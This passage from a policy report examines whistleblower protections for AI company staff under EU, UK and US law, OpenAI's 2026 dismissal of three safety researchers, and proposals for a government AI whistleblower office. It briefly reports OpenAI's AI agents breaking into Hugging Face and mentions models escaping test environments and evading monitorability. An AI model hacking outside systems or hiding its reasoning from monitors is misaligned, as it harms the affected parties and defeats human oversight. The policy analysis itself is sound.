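An authority has three months to respond, which would be too long for an employee worried about a launch, so the employee would usually have to rely on the second condition. The third condition probably worries companies more, but an employee could not meet it by citing a general distrust of regulators and would have to point to the particular circumstances of the case. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for AI workers before August 2026, say that member states have written these rules into national law differently and often allow public disclosure only as a last resort.

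### Proof, secrets and contracts

Under the Directive, employees have to prove even less than under the American contributing-factor test. They need only show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". Unlike California's 90-day presumption, this one has no time limit.

Whistleblowers are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing trade secrets if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless they committed a separate crime to get it. The rules on taking documents as evidence are therefore clearer for European staff than those in OpenAI's policy. A contract cannot waive or limit these rights, even through an arbitration clause signed in advance.

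The Directive leaves much of the rest to national governments. They must penalise employers who retaliate, obstruct a report or reveal a whistleblower's identity, but they choose the amounts. They must also penalise people who knowingly report false information, and ensure full compensation for whistleblowers under national law. The Directive offers no rewards. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 report in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that several states' laws fell short on which breaches people could report and on protection from retaliation. An employee in one country may therefore have weaker rights than a colleague doing the same job in another.

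### Article 87 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, deals with whistleblowers in one sentence. Article 87 applies the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, starting August 2, 2026.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 87 and its starting date did not change. But staff have fewer breaches to report because the postponed rules do not yet apply.

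The delay matters less at frontier developers because their main duties come from the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which have applied since August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, so reports about those models may have to wait.

The Directive lists the laws it covers, and the AI Act did not amend that list to include itself. A national whistleblower law that copied the list may therefore omit the AI Act until the country's parliament updates the law. Koivula and Koch expected such delays in some countries. A court might well apply Article 87 anyway, but an employee would have to go to court to find out.

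Before August 2026, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act had no automatic protection. They could qualify if the same conduct also broke rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the AI Act was a product safety law, so the Directive already covered it. That argument could still help someone whose employer punished them for reporting a breach before that date.

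### What is still outside the law

The Directive has no equivalent of the American "substantial and specific danger" standard, so an employee still needs to suspect a breach. But more dangers involve a breach under the AI Act than under American law. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. They must also protect the model from theft.

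In the earlier pathogen example, SB 53 protects only the tester. In Europe, the tester, the engineer and a contractor could all argue that the company was breaching its duty to reduce the risk, even if it had been honest about the results.

Their position is less certain if the company never releases the model. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Koivula and Koch therefore consider it unclear whether someone who reports a risk from a model used only inside the company would be protected. This is a serious gap, because a model can escape its test environment before any customer has used it. An employee could argue that a breach is "very likely to occur" if the company plans a launch, but not if it intends to use the model only internally.

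The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and the Directive does not override rules on classified information.

### The AI Office's tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, launched its whistleblower tool in November 2025. AIWI called it the first channel in the world dedicated to AI professionals. AIWI had advised the AI Office on the tool's policies, so its favourable view is not fully independent.

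The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from people with a professional connection to companies that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. Through a secure inbox, they can follow the progress of their report and answer the AI Office's questions without revealing who they are. People without such a connection can use a separate complaints tool, which does not accept anonymous complaints, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

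*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes the tool's certified encryption and fixed timetable. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI, only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. These promises matter because the AI Office, as an EU body, did not have to meet the Directive's confidentiality standards for national authorities.

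People may use the AI Office's tool to report suspected breaches of the AI Act and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Directive does not protect every report in the second category. An employee who correctly used the tool to report a danger that broke no law could therefore have only anonymity to rely on if their employer suspected them.

A report to an EU body qualifies for protection on the same terms as one to a national authority, but Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. Some countries, however, were not ready to receive reports about AI. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland, where several American AI companies have offices, had not designated an AI authority to which workers could report.

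The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on how many people have used it or what happened to their reports. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission annual statistics on reports to national authorities, if they collect them centrally, but it does not require this of the AI Office. Until the office publishes its own totals, outsiders cannot tell whether AI staff trust the tool.

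### What the AI Office can do with a report

The AI Office has much stronger powers over models sold in Europe than California's Attorney General has under SB 53. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, examine a model and ask the company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses, or breaks the rules on general-purpose models, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

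The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and how the companies had changed their security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company can be fined just for giving a false or incomplete answer to a formal request, so an employee who sees this happen has a breach to report.

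Insiders could be especially useful because the AI Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An open letter that Uuk describes also complained that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to improve its ability to check them. A confidential report from a tester would be one of the least expensive ways to do so, provided the AI Office had staff available to read it.

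### A code that companies helped to write

The AI Act sets broad duties but does not explain in detail how to meet them. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that companies can use for this. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. More than 1,000 people and organisations from academia, industry and civil society contributed, according to *Will the General Purpose AI Code of Practice Create Safer AI Models*. The drafters also held workshops for AI companies (*Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

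The code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to developers of the most advanced models. They agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter lists seven examples of what this might look like, several of which concern whistleblowing:

- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
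- Staff use the internal channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- It does not retaliate against anyone who gives an authority information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The last example is broader than the Directive, because it covers risks that break no law and applies to "any person" who learned of them through work for the company. But the chapter presents all seven only as "examples of indicators", joined by "and/or". A company could therefore argue that it had satisfied this part of the code in other ways, although one that had just fired a whistleblower would struggle to show that its culture was healthy. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, therefore overstate the commitment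 when they write that signatories "commit not to retaliate".

The example about policies is also loose, because the safety chapter mentions a website only as one way to make the policy available. Google, xAI and Mistral all signed the chapter, but none had published its AI whistleblowing policy by June 2026. They may have complied by showing their policies to staff.

In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how companies should interpret this part of the code. It concentrates on who inside a company should manage risk, and analyses the measure on risk culture in less depth. The loose wording on retaliation deserved closer attention.

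About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, according to Kroet (2025). Anthropic also signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. Meta refused to sign and said the code restricts innovation.

Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. The Commission must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta must obey the same law but demonstrate compliance in another way. Kodama and Chen cite official guidelines under which non-signatories can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

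Joint drafting therefore brought in nearly all the leading Western developers. But an employee cannot sue a company for breaking the code, and its terms on retaliation are too loose to deter companies much. The experts who led work on the safety chapter seem to have recognised that the code was not enough. When the code was published, they wrote that existing legal protections were limited and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for AI whistleblowers. The office did so four months later, without needing the companies' agreement.

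### An engineer in San Francisco

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco, employed under a California contract, works on a model that her company sells in Europe. She finds that the company protects the model's weights so poorly that it may be breaching the AI Act, which applies to the company wherever it is based. She can report the problem through the AI Office's tool, and the office can act on it.

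AIWI says that a California-based employee can use the AI Office's reporting tool but does not get the EU's protection from retaliation, so European law will probably not help her if the company fires her. According to Koivula and Koch, the employee's working relationship must fall under EU law. A colleague in Paris would qualify even with an American contract, and so would someone in San Francisco with a European contract.

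California law may not help her either, because section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of European law. If the poor security also broke a promise in the company's SB 53 safety framework, she could report a breach of California law. But she would be safer taking that report to California's Attorney General than to the AI Office, because a court might not count a European agency as a "government agency". SB 53's separate protection for safety staff does not cover reports to the AI Office.

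She also risks a trade secrets lawsuit, because the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover disclosures to European officials.

AIWI suggests that some Americans in her position could gain protection through the SEC if the company had materially misled its shareholders, but she would have to report to the SEC separately. Without that protection, she would depend on the AI Office to keep her anonymous. She should speak to a lawyer before she sends anything.

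### Britain's list of prescribed persons

The United Kingdom left the EU before the Directive's deadline and has its own law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule. In that respect it is better suited to AI than the Directive. It also covers breaches of foreign law, so a Google DeepMind researcher in London could be protected for telling a manager that the company was breaching the EU's AI Act.

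British workers who report outside their company normally go to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body that the government has listed for a particular subject. The Information Commissioner is listed for data protection, for example, and the Health and Safety Executive for risks to workers and the public from work activities. Workers who report to an unlisted body, such as the EU's AI Office, must meet stricter conditions to keep their protection.

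As of 2025, the list had no body for frontier AI and did not include the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. A researcher who found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might take the result to the Health and Safety Executive, which has little experience with such models. The government could add the Institute to the list without a new act of Parliament. The Institute would understand the report, but it has no power to delay a launch.

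## The White House accord and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just quit as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He had worked there for four months and gave up his equity when he left, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

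Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. They suggested a mandatory "kill switch", a select committee on AI and a pause on the most advanced systems. The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

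Coxon's post got Congress's attention faster than a confidential report probably would have. But it described what AI researchers believe and didn't include a test result or incident that officials could investigate.

### Four promises without a penalty

Three weeks later, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

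- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls.
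- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people responsible for the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so an agency cannot fine a company simply for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and left open the possibility that some measures would later become law.

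Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions any commitment to protect staff who report concerns. This is a practical weakness, because an outside evaluator has to question staff to find out whether a company's controls work. The board committee would hear from the teams that run the controls, but a tester whose manager left her warning out of the team's report would have no reporting channel of her own. If she complained to a California agency that her company had ignored the accord, section 1102.5 would not protect her on that ground alone, because the accord is not a law.

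### How the dismissals unfolded

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Koch and his co-authors date the dismissals to two days after the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July breach, in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the breach independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

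METR published a detailed report in late August. On September 1, The Information reported security concerns about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The concerns were about monitorability, which is how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice if it is planning something harmful. Korbak and Balesni both worked on this problem. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access".

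The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the company responded on X the next day.

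### OpenAI's account and the researchers' account

OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face breach.

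OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations. It may have good reasons, such as the researchers' privacy, the possibility of a lawsuit and the need to protect the information it says they mishandled. But outsiders cannot check its account without those details.

The researchers each describe a different reason for their dismissal:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him in a meeting, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job".
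- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says he did so in coordination with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- **Wang** says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

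In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information and say the article undermined their work. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

The dismissals, the researchers' jobs and both sides' public statements are well documented, but the reasons for the dismissals are not. The only accounts of what OpenAI told each researcher come from the researchers themselves, and information about the alleged misconduct comes only from OpenAI or press reports. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The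 researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

Many people use disappearing messages for privacy, so using them does not prove that anyone revealed a secret. But if the messages are gone, OpenAI may be unable to prove what its staff said, and the researchers may be unable to show that it was harmless.

The two sides also disagree about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation of the breach was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". OpenAI could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing the rules that applied during the summer. If staff needed approval for each exchange with METR, Korbak's reply that talking to METR was his job would not be a sufficient defense. If there was no such rule, OpenAI would have to explain which policy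 he had broken.

Koch and his co-authors see the dismissals as evidence that self-policing does not work, because OpenAI had just promised to share information with evaluators. That conclusion depends on what the researchers shared. A company can, without contradicting itself, support formal audits and punish employees who disclose secrets outside them. But two days after signing the accord, OpenAI dismissed an employee who was an evaluator's contact, and it gave no details in public, so other staff had to guess what they were allowed to tell an evaluator.

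The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, although nobody has measured this. In late November, more than two dozen anonymous sources told Axios about safety disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). So people are still talking, but some are talking to reporters, which the main whistleblower laws for AI staff do not protect.

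### The executive dismissed in January

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in January 2026, when it dismissed a senior safety executive. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* cites a Wall Street Journal report that she had objected to ChatGPT's new "adult mode", which she expected to harm users, and had warned that safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

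SB 53 would be little help to her, because the harms she described fall well short of a catastrophe. Section 1102.5 could cover her if she worked in California and reasonably believed that the weak safeguards broke the law. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her for discrimination even if she had never objected to the launch. A court could ask when the male employee complained, when OpenAI began to investigate and how it had treated other managers accused of discrimination. In the October case, OpenAI has not publicly given a comparably specific reason that a court could test.

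### Twenty House Democrats ask for answers

On October 29, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissal of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, including:

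- what information the three researchers had shared, and with whom;
- why OpenAI considered this a reason to dismiss them;
- whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

"Apparent" is a sensible qualification, because the researchers describe their contacts with outsiders as part of their ordinary work and do not claim that they went to METR to expose wrongdoing.

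The lawmakers also asked about a warning that two OpenAI employees gave executives months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The Times published its report on September 29, the day of the White House accord. The published accounts do not link these two employees to the October dismissals.

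OpenAI has since provided some evidence that the two employees were right. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, it said its new monitoring system had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay. A replay is easier than live monitoring because engineers already know what went wrong. But if the result is accurate, better monitoring might have given OpenAI time to stop the breach.

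Casar had already complained in a September 2 letter that OpenAI had replied to his questions about the July incidents without releasing the logs he had requested (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). The October letter adds that the same reply did not mention the two employees' warnings.

The lawmakers asked for answers by November 13. OpenAI did not have to answer, because House Democrats were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena on their own. News coverage through early December mentions no reply, although OpenAI may have answered privately. It also mentions no lawsuit by the researchers, no official investigation of their dismissals and no new OpenAI rules on contact with evaluators.

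### Can an employee lawfully report to an evaluator?

American whistleblower laws generally protect only reports made to listed recipients, and the main laws do not list private evaluators such as METR. SB 53 covers only reports to certain officials, managers and colleagues, and the statute for defence contractors is similar. Dodd-Frank protects only people who report to the SEC. An employee who reports a real danger only to METR could therefore have no protection under any of these laws.

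An employee could argue that METR should count as part of the company because OpenAI had asked it to investigate. Section 1102.5 protects reports to someone with authority to investigate, but that person must be a superior or another employee, and METR's staff are neither. A court might accept that METR was acting on OpenAI's behalf, at least for the Hugging Face breach, but an employee who relied on this would take a considerable risk.

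Trade-secret law creates a separate problem. An employee does not need immunity for information the company has allowed them to share. But if the company later says they shared more than it allowed, the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act will not protect them, because it covers confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, not to evaluators.

The Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not solve this, since it does not list evaluators as permitted recipients of reports either. Gitau and colleagues' proposed amendment on evaluators would protect an evaluator who reports a developer, but it would not by itself protect an employee who confides in the evaluator. European law is more flexible because the Whistleblower Directive lets a company appoint an outside firm to run its internal reporting channel. A report to an evaluator in that role could be protected if it concerned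 a breach of EU law.

The three researchers might have a better claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. Their work on monitorability may have led them to warn managers about a danger, and SB 53 protects some such warnings. Korbak and Balesni probably qualify as covered employees because they assessed risks from models that might escape control. Whether Wang qualifies would depend on her duties. All three would still need to show that they had reported a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and general disagreement about monitorability might not be enough.

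If the researchers showed that, and that their warnings played some part in their dismissal, OpenAI would have to justify the dismissals with the evidence it has so far kept private. The company could win if that evidence showed serious breaches of a clear rule, even if the warnings had also annoyed its managers.

### Terms that could have prevented the dispute

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with external safety organisations. A written agreement before METR began its investigation could have done this. Aviation offers a model. Before any pilot files a report, the airline, the union and the FAA agree on how they will treat reports. AI would need three sets of terms.

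The agreement between the company and the evaluator would name the employees who may speak to the evaluator. It would list what they may share freely, what needs approval and what they may never share, such as model weights. A named official would decide unclear cases within a day, since an investigation can raise questions nobody foresaw. All written exchanges would go through a system that keeps records. The evaluator would keep the information confidential and could interview staff without their managers present.

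**Between the company and its staff.** The company would give each named employee a copy of these terms and a contractual promise not to punish good-faith disclosures that followed them. The promise is needed because an at-will employer can otherwise dismiss someone even for doing exactly what it asked. Any stricter rules would apply only after the employee had received them in writing. Before dismissing one of the evaluator's contacts during an investigation, the company would have to give written reasons to the board's independent committee.

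Under an agreement between the evaluator and the government, the evaluator would tell a public authority about any serious danger that the company failed to address, and about any dismissal that disrupted the investigation. The authority would accept these reports and protect the names of the staff involved. Because an agreement cannot change a whistleblower statute, a legislature would have to provide that a report to an approved evaluator counts as a report to the authority, and extend trade-secret immunity to such reports.

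These terms would have helped Korbak most, because his exchanges with METR could have been checked against the list. They would have helped Balesni less, since he was also dealing with other companies. An agreement with METR also would not have covered any messages from the three researchers to Greenblatt at Redwood Research. Wang's case is about access to an email account, and OpenAI could check her version of events against its own IT records.

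Such terms would still let OpenAI dismiss someone who had leaked secrets, because they would protect only disclosures that the agreement allowed. The company would first have to explain its reasons to the board committee, which might take a few days, and it could suspend the person's access to sensitive systems in the meantime.

The companies that signed the accord have promised to use independent evaluators and to meet regularly about standards. They could adopt the first two sets of terms at one of those meetings, without waiting for Congress.

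## Proposals for a government office for AI whistleblowers

No federal agency in the United States has the job of receiving warnings from AI company staff. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked to other industries to learn what would persuade people to use such an office. They envisioned a central office for the whole AI industry that would investigate tips and offer whistleblowers money or protection.

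### Thirty known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Almost three-quarters are American. Fraud and safety violations are the most common kinds of wrongdoing in the sample.

The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, reading interviews, news reports and academic articles, and filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report. They left a field blank when the evidence was weak, so many of their results are ranges. For example, 15 of the 30 whistleblowers had a postgraduate degree and the education of five more was unknown, so the share with a postgraduate degree is between 50% and 67%.

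Motives are hard to classify because whistleblowers have reason to claim noble ones. Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts and considered what colleagues who kept quiet stood to gain or lose. They concluded that at least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. But only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the last figure is weak evidence of how the others would have responded to a reward.

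At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% of the final reports went to outsiders.

Only four people sought anonymity. All four got it, but two later lost it. Between 57 and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and at least four received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57% and helped those of 17 to 30%.

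Many people who reported had hesitated first. Between 43 and 83% feared retaliation, 40 to 83% doubted that anyone would act, and 47 to 77% faced social pressure.

### What famous cases leave out

Everyone in the sample spoke up and eventually got attention. People who kept quiet, or whose reports were ignored, rarely appear on public lists. Without them for comparison, nobody can tell which conditions lead a person to report. Beri and Baker gathered some information about colleagues who kept quiet, but it was too sparse to publish.

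Fame distorts the results in other ways. Anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous, so the share who sought anonymity (13%) doesn't show how many AI staff would want it. Beri and Baker recognise this, and suspect that distress also kept some people from thinking about anonymity. Journalists may also prefer to write about people who suffered, which would inflate the figure for retaliation.

Even a representative sample of 30 would give a result such as 57% a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A fifth of the cases also come from intelligence work, including three from the National Security Agency, and most involve organisations with more than 10,000 employees. An AI safety team is far smaller, and its members are easier to identify.

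Other research supports some of the findings. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 people who reported fraud by drug companies. Although they could claim a share of the money recovered, their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, and half of them reported stress-related health problems. The finding that only half of the first reports were internal is less reliable, because the SEC's figures for its award winners suggest a larger share.

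### Ten recommendations

Beri and Baker recommend that the government:

1. pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty;
2. set penalties high enough that breaking the law does not pay;
3. ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively;
4. offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence;
5. accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform;
6. protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity;
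7. give the office enough staff and money to process tips well;
8. publicise the office through press releases and mandatory training;
9. build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders;
10. offer advice, including on whether someone has reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred.

They also suggest special visas for foreign informants, who might know about smuggled AI chips, for example.

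Beri and Baker base their case for rewards mainly on other research. They cite a review of experiments, which found that money makes people more likely to report, although the evidence conflicts on whether it weakens moral motives. They also use an economic model in which the best reward rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and what the whistleblower loses by reporting it. Both could be very large in AI, so Beri and Baker suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of the penalties than the SEC's 10 to 30%, unless the penalties are large enough for that share to suffice. But the reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and a whistleblower could arrange a violation and split the profit.

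A reward depends on a penalty, so the advice service would be more useful than a reward to someone reporting a lawful but dangerous launch, provided the service also covered dangers that break no law. It would also be cheap and could start before Congress agreed on any penalties.

Beri and Baker warn that a very generous programme might make companies resist other rules, such as audits. They suggest starting with a few laws and adding more later.

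### Why a company might want the hotline

In April 2025, Bullock and Arnold, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), commented on the draft of California's expert report on frontier AI. They argued in their comment, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), that handling disclosures well might matter even more than preventing retaliation. They expected that, by default, there would be no clear chain of command for a warning about AI, so an official who received one might not know whom to tell or how to protect it.

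One proposal is for a secure government hotline or office, which its proponents argue would benefit everyone. Whistleblowers would have more assurance that someone would use their information, which would help justify the risk they took. The government could respond faster. Companies would know that their trade secrets were going to people trained to protect them, with less risk of a leak to competitors.

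The final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions secure channels to a company's board or "a designated entity in the government", but SB 53 did not create a specialist office for whistleblowers.

The benefit to companies depends on whether staff would otherwise go to the press. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article on AI whistleblowing has worked with many whistleblowers, and reports that almost all of them tried an official channel without success before approaching the media. This is one reporter's experience, but it suggests that a government office would prevent some leaks, provided it responded to reports.

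LawAI also points to existing laws for railway and lorry workers, which direct an agency to set up a process for reporting security problems. If Congress protected only reports made to the office, an option LawAI raises, employees would have no other protected way to report if the office failed them. Congress could instead make the office the normal route for confidential technical evidence and still protect a report to a member of Congress or an inspector general if the office missed its deadline.

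### What AIWI's guide adds

In July 2026, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment published a guide by Ganz and Koch that covers seven areas: what people may report, who gets protection, what employers may not do, where reports can go, remedies, notices to staff, and the duties of the agencies that receive reports. Much of the guide applies to any whistleblower law.

The guide's rules on agencies are the most useful for designing an office. Besides access to AI experts, an agency would need secure systems that accept anonymous reports. It would have fixed deadlines for acknowledging a report and for giving the whistleblower a substantive reply. The guide cites the EU's limits of seven days for the acknowledgement and three months for the reply. Independent fact-finders would oversee investigations and let the whistleblower contribute. The agency would regularly publish how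 many cases it received, how long they took and how they ended.

Ganz and Koch also want to rule out some common defences. A report should qualify for protection regardless of the person's motive, and even if someone else had already made it or reporting problems was part of the person's job. They would extend protection to people the company wrongly suspects of reporting. They would also have the board govern the company's internal reporting channel, independently of executives and the legal team.

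They call the belief that nothing will happen the primary deterrent to whistleblowing, but fear of retaliation and social pressure were about as common in Beri and Baker's figures. Still, a government office can do more about its own slow replies than about how an employee's colleagues behave.

### From intake to reply

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill before the House of Representatives, comes closest to a federal blueprint. Within 180 days of its becoming law, an Under Secretary of Commerce would have to open a confidential channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. A report would include the date, the reason the incident was critical and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Whoever filed the report could amend it later.

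A channel for reporting incidents suits employees who have seen an incident, but not those who expect a disaster. The bill creates a separate channel for reports of catastrophic risk, though only large developers could use it. An AI whistleblower office would need to accept these warnings from employees too, and ask what they had seen, what they feared and when the company planned to launch.

Employees should get advice before they send anything confidential. An adviser could explain which law protects the report, who may receive it and what to leave out. The adviser should not work for the investigators, so that people can ask a question without starting a case. AIWI already runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously consult independent experts over a secure platform. Insiders must not reveal confidential information to these experts, so the experts cannot judge actual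 test results.

Technical staff would then sort the reports, asking how serious and imminent the danger was, whether the evidence supported the claim, and what else they needed to know. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer but says only that she "may" review one from the public. An employee's report would count as one from the public, so officials could legally leave it unread. Congress could fix this by changing "may" to "must" for reports from people who work with the models.

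The bill limits access to officials with a specific need to know. An office could go further by storing names separately from reports, or by returning proof of identity to the sender, as NASA does for pilots. The bill also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports. This would allow more officials to act on a report but add to the number of people who might expose an employee, so the office should remove identifying details before sharing it.

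After sorting the reports, the office would refer each one to someone who could act on it. Reports of retaliation would go to the Labor Department, suspected crimes to prosecutors, and warnings of imminent catastrophe to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have the power to suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act. The EU's AI Office already performs several of these functions. Its whistleblower tool offers advice, refers some reports to national agencies and can lead to investigations, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*.

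A referral achieves little if nobody can investigate it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a 2026 analysis from the Canary Institute, objects that the FRONTIER Act creates a reporting desk with no power to demand documents. In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports and a separate board with subpoena powers investigates accidents. The board described in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) might supply the missing investigators if Congress gave it the power to compel evidence.

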